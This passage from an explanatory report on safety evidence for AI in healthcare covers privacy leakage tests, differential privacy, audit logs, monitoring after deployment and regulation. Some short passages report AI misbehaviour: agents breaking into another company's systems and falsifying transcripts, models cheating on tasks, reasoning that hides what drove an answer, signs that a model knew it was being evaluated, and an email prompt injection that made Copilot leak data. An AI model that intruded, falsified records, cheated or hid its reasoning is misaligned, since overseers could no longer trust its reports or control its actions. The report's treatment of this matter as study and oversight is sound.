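| Retrieved records | Staff can reach only their own patients' records | Accounts without permission fail to obtain a planted record of a fictitious patient |
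| Outputs | Each letter concerns only one patient | A program compares the names and diagnoses in each letter with that patient's record |
| Logs | The supplier deletes them after 90 days | A search of logs and backups after the deadline finds no trace of planted entries |
| Supplier's servers | The supplier's employees cannot read stored data | Only the hospital holds the encryption keys, and an outside inspector has checked this |

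A contract gives the hospital a legal claim if the supplier breaks it, but it is evidence only of what the supplier has agreed to do. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes a similar view in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a company could cite a contractual ban on identifying people only as a complement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore the contract.

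Technical evidence of data protection has limits. Encryption protects stored records, but an ordinary server must decrypt them before the model can read them. If 3,000 attempts to obtain a fictitious patient's record all fail, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the success rate, but only for attempts of the same kind.

### Measuring leakage from a model

A membership inference test checks whether a given person's record was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive, for example if developers trained the model only on records from an HIV clinic's patients. An extraction test checks whether the model reproduces the record's contents. Both tests need a comparison group of similar people whose records the developers did not use, because a model can often predict a patient's next diagnosis from general medical patterns.

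Average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy risk. Suppose an insurer has a list of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. One test flags 50 percent of the 1,000 (its true-positive rate) but also 10 percent of everyone else (its false-positive rate). Its average accuracy across the two groups is 70 percent, but fewer than 5 percent of the 10,400 people it flags were in the data. A second test flags only 10 percent of the 1,000 and 0.1 percent of everyone else. Its average accuracy is only 55 percent, yet about half of the 199 people it flags were in the data. The second test is the greater threat to the people it identifies, so auditors should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

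Measuring a false-positive rate as low as 0.1 percent takes a large comparison group. At that rate, 1,000 outsiders would produce one false positive and 10,000 would produce ten, which still gives only a rough estimate.

### Results for medical models

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of 228,508 patients to predict how a patient's medical history will continue. They then compared its predictions for those patients with its predictions for others. Given 320 to 400 coded items from a history, the model predicted the next 100 only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for the patients it was trained on.

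There could still be a serious leak despite that average, because the gap would be the same if the model did no better than usual for 99 percent of training patients and 60 to 70 points better for the other 1 percent.

The researchers also tested patients diagnosed with depression. They gave the model just enough of each patient's history to single out that patient, leaving out the diagnosis, and counted how often the model produced it. The best version of the model did so in 16.4 percent of attempts for patients in its training data and 16.8 percent for the others. It also produced the diagnosis in 11 to 12 percent of attempts for patients with no depression diagnosis in their records, so an outsider who saw this diagnosis in the output would have learned little. However, the prompts were very short, and the diagnosis may have come too late in some histories for the model to reach it.

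A more sensitive test used information that the model could not guess. Before training another copy, the researchers added a random label, A or B, to each patient's record. After training, they measured how well the model could recover the label from the rest of the record. The AUC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500, the same as guessing, for the others. The model had retained some information about individual patients, but not enough to reveal their labels reliably. The same test recovered the labels almost perfectly from a model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients, which showed that the test could detect memorization.

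The model had only about 50 million weights, and larger ones may retain more. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports stronger signs that particular records were in the training data for two larger language models than for the older GPT-2, after all three were fine-tuned on medical text. Its test's advantage over weaker ones grew as the permitted false-positive rate fell, so a comparison of average accuracy would have understated that advantage.

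Such further training, called fine-tuning, can leak a lot of information about the training texts. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) compares several tests on a model with three billion weights. After fine-tuning on a medical data set called MedInstruct, one test recognized 41.2 percent of the training texts at a 1 percent false-positive rate, while another recognized 1 percent, no better than guessing. The first test recognized only 2.4 percent after fine-tuning on a different medical data set. A supplier that ran only the weaker test on MedInstruct could honestly have reported finding no leak.

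Hospitals can themselves run some tests on health-record models. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) provides a free set that does not require access to a model's weights.

A hospital might also try to check a supplier's promise not to train on the hospital's prompts by including a fictitious patient in some of them and later asking a new version of the model about that patient. If the model gave the details, that would suggest the supplier had broken its promise. If it did not, the hospital would have little evidence that the supplier had kept it, because Stibbe and colleagues could barely detect labels that they knew were in the training data.

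### Differential privacy

Leakage tests cover only the methods that testers try, whereas differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on leakage by any method, including those not yet invented. During training, developers limit how much any one record can change the model, then add random noise to hide the remaining influence.

Let D be a data set that contains a given record, D′ the same data set without it, and M the training procedure. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

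P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

The limit on membership tests follows directly. For any test, let S be the set of models for which it answers "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

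true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, if δ is negligible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 percent |
| 2 | 0.74 percent |
| 4 | 5.5 percent |
| 8 | No limit from this formula, because the result exceeds 100 percent |

Exchanging D and D′ gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 that limit is 99.97 percent, too high to be useful in practice. A model with ε = 8 may leak very little, but its developers would have to show this by testing.

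*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with one billion weights, which its developers trained with differential privacy from the start (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). To test for memorization, they gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but they did detect some in every earlier Gemma model they tested that was trained without differential privacy.

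The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If a text appears in two sequences, the effective ε doubles to 4. Google's procedure could use the same document up to seven times, which would raise the effective ε to 14, where the formula gives no limit. This matters for hospitals because a patient may have hundreds of notes and doctors often copy text from one note to the next. Removing duplicates would not fully solve the problem. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that standard methods of removing duplicates miss near-duplicates, each of which can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. A hospital should therefore ask for an ε calculated per patient.

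The privacy protection also reduced the model's performance. VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8 percent for Gemma 3, a model of the same size without differential privacy. On ARC-E, a set of easier science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8 percent and Gemma 3 scored 71.3 percent. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Google's developers consider VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

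Developers often preserve accuracy by applying differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. This protects the records used for fine-tuning, such as a hospital's, but not the personal data the supplier used to train the original model.

### Why removing names is weak evidence

Suppliers often say they trained a model on de-identified data, meaning that they changed the records so that nobody could connect them to the people they describe. In *Explaining de-identification*, Rijo (2026) describes the purpose as legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identify people.

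Removing names is rarely enough to make records anonymous, because a combination of other details can identify a patient. Suppose a hospital removes the names of 200,000 patients but keeps each patient's birth date, sex and home district. Eighty years of birth dates, two sexes and 20 districts give nearly 1.2 million combinations. If the patients were spread evenly among them, about 84 percent would be the only person with their combination. A neighbor who knew such a patient's birth date could find their diagnoses.

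The EDPB's draft guidelines propose three criteria for anonymous data: no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can link a record to other information about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but showing this requires further analysis. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in a data set, since motives can change and identification can happen by accident.

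An inference counts against anonymity only if it depends on the person's own record. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loans that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and uses this to make a prediction about a new customer. The prediction affects the customer but reveals nothing from any particular borrower's old record. When it is unclear whether an inference depends on a person's record, the EDPB suggests comparing it with one made from data that exclude that record. Differential privacy is defined by a similar comparison.

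Prompts can still contain personal data after names are removed. If a supplier processes records on a hospital's behalf and the hospital can identify the patients, the EDPB treats the records as personal data for the supplier too, and the supplier has legal duties to protect them.

### What European regulators expect

Developers sometimes claim that a trained model is anonymous even though the training data were not. If so, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the model itself. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators should judge such claims case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, deliberately or by accident, must be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average.

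The required evidence depends on who can access the model. A model that anyone can download may need stronger evidence than one that only a hospital's employees can use. Filters on the model's answers can make queries safer, but they do not protect against someone who has the weights.

The EDPB wants regulators to examine how developers chose and filtered the data, whether they used methods such as differential privacy, and how they tested the model against known attacks. The records should include who ran the tests, when, how and with what results. The EDPB accepts that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If a regulator cannot confirm that the developer's measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

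A hospital that buys a model also has duties. If the model still contains personal data, the hospital should make an appropriate check that the developer did not obtain or use the data unlawfully. For models trained on text from the internet, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers make an inventory of the data and filter out unnecessary personal information. A buyer could ask to see the inventory and the filtering rules.

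The EDPB also expects to see any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one. The GDPR requires this assessment when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. In it, the organization explains what it will do with the data, why it needs the data, what the risks are, and how it will reduce them. Like a safety case, the assessment is an argument, and it is weak if its only support is the supplier's contract.

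The 2024 opinion relies on 2014 criteria for anonymous data, which the draft guidelines will update. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until October 30, 2026.

The law may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use them to identify a person. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states rejected this in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026. They want to keep the current definition, add standards for replacing names with codes, and allow the use of sensitive data to train AI under new safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on a position. On November 17, *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes to the GDPR as planned, so companies should use the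 existing definition for now.

### Conflicts between privacy and safety

Investigators can explain an error in a discharge letter more easily if the hospital has kept the prompt, the retrieved records and the draft. But someone could steal or misuse each stored copy. The hospital can store fewer copies by logging a reference to the exact version of each record instead of its text. It can also log a digital fingerprint of the record, which makes later changes detectable. This works only if the record system keeps old versions.

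Hospitals can also restrict access to the full logs and delete them after a fixed period, unless an investigation is under way. The period should depend on how long errors take to discover. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip 81 days after its model had sent it. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days might have been unable to reconstruct such an incident, or even to discover it.

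Testing for unequal performance also conflicts with protecting personal data, because a hospital needs to know its patients' ethnicity to find out whether an X-ray tool misses more urgent findings in one ethnic group. The EDPB's opinion allows developers to use personal data to look for bias if they state this purpose clearly and cannot achieve it with other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records. The EDPB also notes that the EU's AI Act has specific rules on using sensitive data for this purpose in high-risk systems.

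One solution is to store ethnicity separately from the test results and let a small team combine them, publishing only totals. Even totals can identify people when a group is small. If a report states that the tool missed the only urgent case in a group of three, the patient's relatives may know who it was. Withholding results for small groups protects those patients, but it also hides results for the groups with the weakest safety evidence. Several hospitals could combine their results to make the groups larger.

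Adding noise to protect privacy has a similar effect. Suppose a hospital uses differential privacy with ε = 1 to publish how many urgent X-rays the tool missed in each group. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 cases. For a group with 1,000 urgent X-rays, this changes the miss rate by about 0.14 percentage points. For a group with 20, it changes the rate by about 7 points, enough to hide a serious problem.

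Noise during training can also make a model worse for small groups. A limit on what the model can learn from one patient also limits what it can learn from five patients with the same rare disease. VaultGemma's low score on factual questions may partly reflect this, since many facts appear in only a few documents. Developers should measure accuracy for each group with and without the noise. If accuracy drops too much for a small group, they can use less noise and restrict access to the model more tightly, although this replaces part of the mathematical guarantee with controls that someone has to keep checking.

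A hospital can often avoid this last conflict by not training on patients' records. The discharge-letter tool, for example, can retrieve a patient's record when it writes a letter. The hospital must then show that the tool never retrieves the wrong patient's record or reveals a record to someone who is not authorised to see it, but it does not need to show that the model no longer retains patients' data.

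## Records that let others reconstruct a decision

Suppose a patient has a stroke three weeks after leaving the hospital, and the family doctor points out that the discharge letter never mentioned a blood thinner. An investigator has to find out whether the AI tool left the drug out, why, and who could have caught the error. The investigator can do this only if the system is auditable, meaning an outsider can use its records to reconstruct and check what it did and why.

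Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need logs of all inputs and outputs for each part of the system, documents on how developers built and changed it, and details of the other software it used. Public databases of AI incidents contain little of this because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. For example, researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's or had identified them and complied anyway. These two failures could require different fixes.

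### A sample log entry

For the missing blood thinner, a useful log entry might look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | What investigators could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Letter 48213 for patient 7719, requested by Dr. Osei on March 3 at 14:02:11 | Which patient and which run of the tool to examine |
| Model and settings | Supplier's version of January 15, with its randomness settings | Whether an update caused the error |
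| Instructions | Hospital's standard instructions, version 12 | Whether a change in wording, such as "keep it to one page", caused it |
| Retrieved material | Progress notes (version 3) and laboratory results (version 8), but no pharmacy record | Whether the model ever received the drug's name |
| Draft | Full text, finished at 14:02:19, with no blood thinner | Whether the doctor deleted the drug |
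| Automatic checks | Comparison with the prescription timed out at 14:02:24 | Whether the safeguard ran |
| What the doctor saw | The draft, from 14:02:24, without a warning | Whether the doctor ignored a warning |
| What the doctor did | Changed one sentence and signed at 14:02:58 | Whether anyone had time to review the draft |
| Action | Letter sent to the family doctor at 14:03:05 | Who received the wrong letter |

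The log shows that the model never received the pharmacy record, so a better model might not have helped. With only the letter, the hospital would probably blame the model. The program that should have caught the missing record timed out, and the hospital's software passed the draft on anyway. The doctor saw no warning and signed 34 seconds later. The log cannot show whether the doctor read the draft in that time.

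A bank's log for a loan decision needs similar fields, plus the applicant's score, the cutoff in force that day and the reason the bank gave. Without the cutoff, nobody could tell later whether the applicant had a low score or the bank had just raised its standard.

Storing the text is a bigger problem for privacy than for disk space. At 200 kilobytes per entry, 100,000 letters a year would take up 20 gigabytes, less than many phones hold.

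### Why running the model again is not enough

If a draft wasn't stored, an investigator may not be able to reproduce it by running the model again on the same patient's record, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much the choices vary, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include both.

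Even with the same settings, the output can change because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. In a supplier's data center, the order of such additions can depend on how many other requests the computer is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and therefore the text that follows.

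An omission that occurs in only a few percent of runs may not recur in 20 new ones, so failing to reproduce an error is weak evidence that it never happened. The hospital therefore has to store the original draft.

New runs are more useful for finding the cause. Suppose the pharmacy record did reach the model, and the investigator suspects that a long note from another clinic made the model more likely to omit the drug. The investigator could run the model 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the drug is missing from 30 letters written with the note and 2 written without it, the note very probably contributed. This experiment requires the same model, settings and instructions as on the day of the error.

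### When the supplier changes or retires the model

A supplier can change a model without changing the product's name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company thought the problem might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually. If the developer was unsure, a hospital that knew only the product's name would have had little chance of finding the cause. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log what changes in each version, including the training data, training methods and surrounding software.

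A hospital can reduce the problem by using a fixed version, recording its exact identifier in every log entry and testing any replacement before switching. But the version remains available only while the supplier keeps it. In 2026, METR investigated an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. That was a research model OpenAI did not intend to sell. For a product, the hospital's contract should require the supplier to keep each version available to investigators for as long as the hospital keeps its logs.

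If the developer has published the model's weights, the hospital can keep its own copy. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The hospital must also keep the software that runs the model, because a different version of that software may produce different letters.

### Agents that act through several systems

An agent that orders a blood test might read the patient's record, check the laboratory's schedule, place the order and message a nurse. The record of what it did is then split across four systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, notes that an agent's effects can extend beyond the tool it uses to the wider computer system. It also stresses that investigators need to know which identity the agent used for each action. If the agent borrows a doctor's account, the laboratory's log will show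 that the doctor ordered the test. The agent should have its own account, with a record of the person it was acting for.

Investigators also need to match entries across logs and establish their sequence. If the laboratory's clock is 40 seconds slow, its log may show an order arriving before the agent placed it. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the clocks synchronized, and the agent can pass each task's number to every system so that investigators can match the entries. Gaps also add up across logs. If five systems each keep a complete record for 95 percent of tasks, independently of one another, investigators can fully reconstruct only about 77 percent of the tasks (0.95⁵).

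Ezell and colleagues also propose recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. An agent that ordered the same test twice may have been unable to see the first order, and its own log might not show this.

### Protecting the log from changes

After an accident, someone may want to alter the log. A common way to make changes visible is to link the entries with digital fingerprints, or hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text and that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

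hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

If someone later adds a warning to the entry for letter 48213, the entry's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate all of these hashes. The hospital can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside organization every day, because a rewritten log would not match the hashes that organization holds.

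This method cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated from the OpenAI incident. Software that the agent cannot change should therefore write the log, and investigators should compare the log with records from the systems the agent used.

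### Legal duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement starts on December 2, 2027, for uses the act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the law requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a hospital and its supplier still have to decide whether to log items such as the missing pharmacy record.

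Developers must also prepare technical documentation with at least the elements in the act's Annex IV, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. They must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a much shorter minimum of six months for logs under the developer's control, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Organizations that use the systems have the same six-month minimum.

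Logs kept for only six months are deleted too soon to investigate some harms. The MASAI trial had to follow women for about two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A clinic that deleted its logs after six months could not find out what the AI had marked on many of the mammograms where cancer was missed.

Suppliers may keep data for even less time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Such an agreement is good for patients' privacy, but the hospital must then keep the only copy.

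Common standards for what logs should contain are close to completion. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will describe requirements and a shared structure for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that in June 2026 it was at the final-draft stage and a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment.

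UN Regulation No. 157, a more specific rule for cars with automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs when the system turns on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency maneuver. Investigators can use these records to establish whether the driver or the system was in control at the time of a crash, but not what the cameras detected.

### Whether a model's explanation is evidence

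An investigator can also ask the model why it left the drug out. The model generates its reply as new text, like any other output, and the reply may have nothing to do with the original run. In the sample case, the model might say it had considered the blood thinner unimportant, although the log shows that it never received the pharmacy record.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it can influence the answer. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a task before they cheated. But the written reasoning can leave out what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the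 hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent, so an investigator who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the cause.

Those models are old, but newer ones may be harder to investigate this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

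Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe this activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true ones, so the researchers needed to confirm their findings with other methods, which they did.

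*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that this weakness is unavoidable because a model computes with numbers, and any translation into words can lose something. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but according to Lindsey, its interpretability team judged in December 2026 that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

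An explanation can still give an investigator an idea to test. If the note from another clinic appears in the model's reasoning, for example, the investigator can remove the note and see whether the omissions become less frequent. The result is much stronger evidence than the explanation.

### The Cruise accident and accountability

Good records do not guarantee that regulators will get a full account. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

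Cruise had a video that showed the dragging. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees left the dragging out of a verbal summary they gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the morning after the crash. They tried to show the video, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that was supposed to cover events after the crash but also left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but did not correct its account in a report ten days after the accident.

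California suspended Cruise's license to run driverless cars, and the company lost much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to the news report *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. That November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A three-year agreement with prosecutors also required it to set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. The employees Cruise identified as responsible no longer worked there.

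The taxi's movements were auditable, since anyone with the whole video could see what had happened. The failure was in accountability, which requires named people to produce the records and answer for them. Investigators could still compare Cruise's reports with the video, which made the omission much easier to prove.

A hospital should therefore decide before an accident who must give the records to investigators, how soon, and who will check that the written account matches the log. Its contract should require the supplier to name someone with the same duties. A deadline matters because a company can take months to report an incident, as happened with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

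The hospital should also record who made the decisions behind the system. The sample entry names only Dr. Osei, who signed the letter after 34 seconds. Someone else decided that a draft could go forward without a warning when the prescription check timed out, and that person should have to answer for the decision too. If the record leaves out their name, reviewers could easily hold the doctor solely responsible.

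## Monitoring, incidents and changes after deployment

A hospital approves an X-ray tool based on tests done before anyone relied on it. Then a flu season brings sicker patients, the emergency department buys new portable machines, radiologists come to trust the tool, and the supplier releases a new model. Driverless cars similarly encounter new construction sites every week. After such changes, the original test results may no longer describe how the system performs, so the hospital or company has to keep measuring performance and decide in advance what it will do if performance falls.

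### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Suppose the hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month, ten of which show a collapsed lung. The tool flags 200 X-rays, including nine of the ten. Its sensitivity for collapsed lungs later falls from 90 to 80 percent.

The easiest indicators to monitor are those available immediately, such as the number of flagged X-rays or the share that come from portable machines. They can give early warning of a large change, but they would miss this one, where the tool now flags 199 X-rays a month instead of 200.

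To measure sensitivity directly, the hospital needs the true diagnosis for every X-ray, including those the tool did not flag. Its radiologists read them all, so the diagnoses are available within days. If they read only the flagged ones, staff would have to check a sample of the other 1,800. With 100 checks a month, they would find a missed collapsed lung about once every 18 months before the decline and once every nine months after it. In breast screening, as in the MASAI trial, the true diagnosis can take two years to establish.

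Even when diagnoses are prompt and complete, chance makes the monthly count of misses unreliable. The tool used to miss an average of one collapsed lung a month and now averages two, but it sometimes missed two or three in a month when it was working well. The hospital has to choose how many misses in a month will trigger an investigation.

| Misses in a month that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice the decline |
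|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 8 months |
| 5 | 51 years | 2.5 years |

With a threshold of four, the hospital has about a 21 percent chance of still not noticing the decline after a year. A running score can reveal the decline sooner from the same cases. Staff add 6 points for each miss, subtract 1 for each collapsed lung the tool catches, and never let the score go below zero. The score tends to fall when sensitivity is 90 percent and rise when it is 80 percent. If the alarm sounds at 29 points, false alarms are about as rare as with a threshold of four, but the hospital notices the decline after an average of 58 cases, or about six months.

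Ten similar hospitals that shared one running score would see 58 cases in less than three weeks. But sharing a score works only if the tool gets worse at all of them. If it gets worse at just one hospital, perhaps because of a new X-ray machine, the combined sensitivity falls only from 90 to 89 percent. Hospitals therefore need both shared and local monitoring.

An alarm shows that something may have changed, but not what. Investigators would check whether the missed cases have something in common, such as a machine or a model version, and whether radiologists have started labeling cases differently. Because this can take weeks, the hospital should be able to restrict the tool before the cause is known, for example by turning it off for portable X-rays. It could also withdraw the tool and return to reading X-rays in order of arrival, but the urgent cases the tool still catches would then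 wait longer. A named person needs the authority to restrict or withdraw the tool without asking the supplier.

### Changes the manufacturer plans in advance

Manufacturers of AI medical devices often want to retrain their models after release. In the United States, a significant change to a device can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes frequent updates slow and expensive. In August 2025 the agency issued final guidance on an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorizes the plan, can make them without applying again each time.

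FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. A plan for the X-ray tool might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the model twice a year on recent X-rays, including those from new portable machines, without changing what it looks for |
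| Methods | Test each version on new X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data; release it only if the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity lies above 90 percent for both fixed and portable machines; install it at one hospital first |
| Assessment of effects | Retraining could improve results for portable X-rays and worsen them for others, or increase false flags and so delay other patients; explain how the tests would detect each problem |

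The manufacturer could not use this plan to start flagging findings in children, or to let the tool clear X-rays that no radiologist reads. Changes outside the authorized plan still need FDA review, as StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which changes need a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

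A plan that compares each version only with the previous one can allow performance to decline gradually. Suppose a new version passes if its sensitivity is no more than one percentage point lower than its predecessor's. Five updates could then reduce sensitivity from 94 to 89 percent, even though each passed. The manufacturer should also compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

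This approach suits a manufacturer that trains its own model, but it is a poor fit for a product built on another company's language model, because the supplier decides what to change and when. The manufacturer can still plan the changes it controls, such as new instructions to the model or a better program for selecting records. It could also list replacing the supplier's model with its successor as a planned change, and repeat all its tests before switching. But it could not describe how the successor will differ, so a regulator would have little basis for judging the likely effects in advance.

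Even that arrangement works only if the manufacturer can keep using the old version until the new one passes its tests, so its contract with the supplier should guarantee a notice period longer than the testing takes.

### How much evidence survives an update

Littlewood's rule restarts the count of failure-free runs after every repair, so a system that changes every few weeks would never accumulate much evidence. According to Salako and Muhammad, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference so that safe operation before a change can support a claim of safety after it, if the change is assumed to be an improvement. Related work found that earlier operation can strengthen a claim about the new version while data on that version are still scarce.

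Suppose a company is 95 percent confident that the old version fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse. The doubts of 5 and 10 percent add up to 15 percent, so the company can be at least 85 percent confident that the new version also fails less than once in 1,000 uses. That is much better than starting from nothing, but the company needs separate evidence to justify the 90 percent figure.

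Waymo's experience with school buses shows how changing one part of the software can make existing features cause unsafe behavior. Its cars have features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, the company produced a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the features were not new, but the behavior appeared only with that release. A test of the new predictions alone might have shown an improvement.

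Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. In October its engineers traced the cause while analyzing a rise in such cases. They installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behavior and no collisions.

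Waymo's fix also needed evidence that it worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations the agency is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Starting small and widening use

No test before release can reveal every problem, so a company can limit the harm by starting with a few users under close supervision and adding more as evidence accumulates.

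On September 10, 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up in 2025 by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), recommended staged authorizations similar to the "L-plates" on learner drivers' cars in Britain. New models would work under close supervision and tight restrictions until they had been shown to be safe in real use (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The commission also recommended monitoring AI devices throughout their working lives instead of relying on a single approval. The government has yet to respond.

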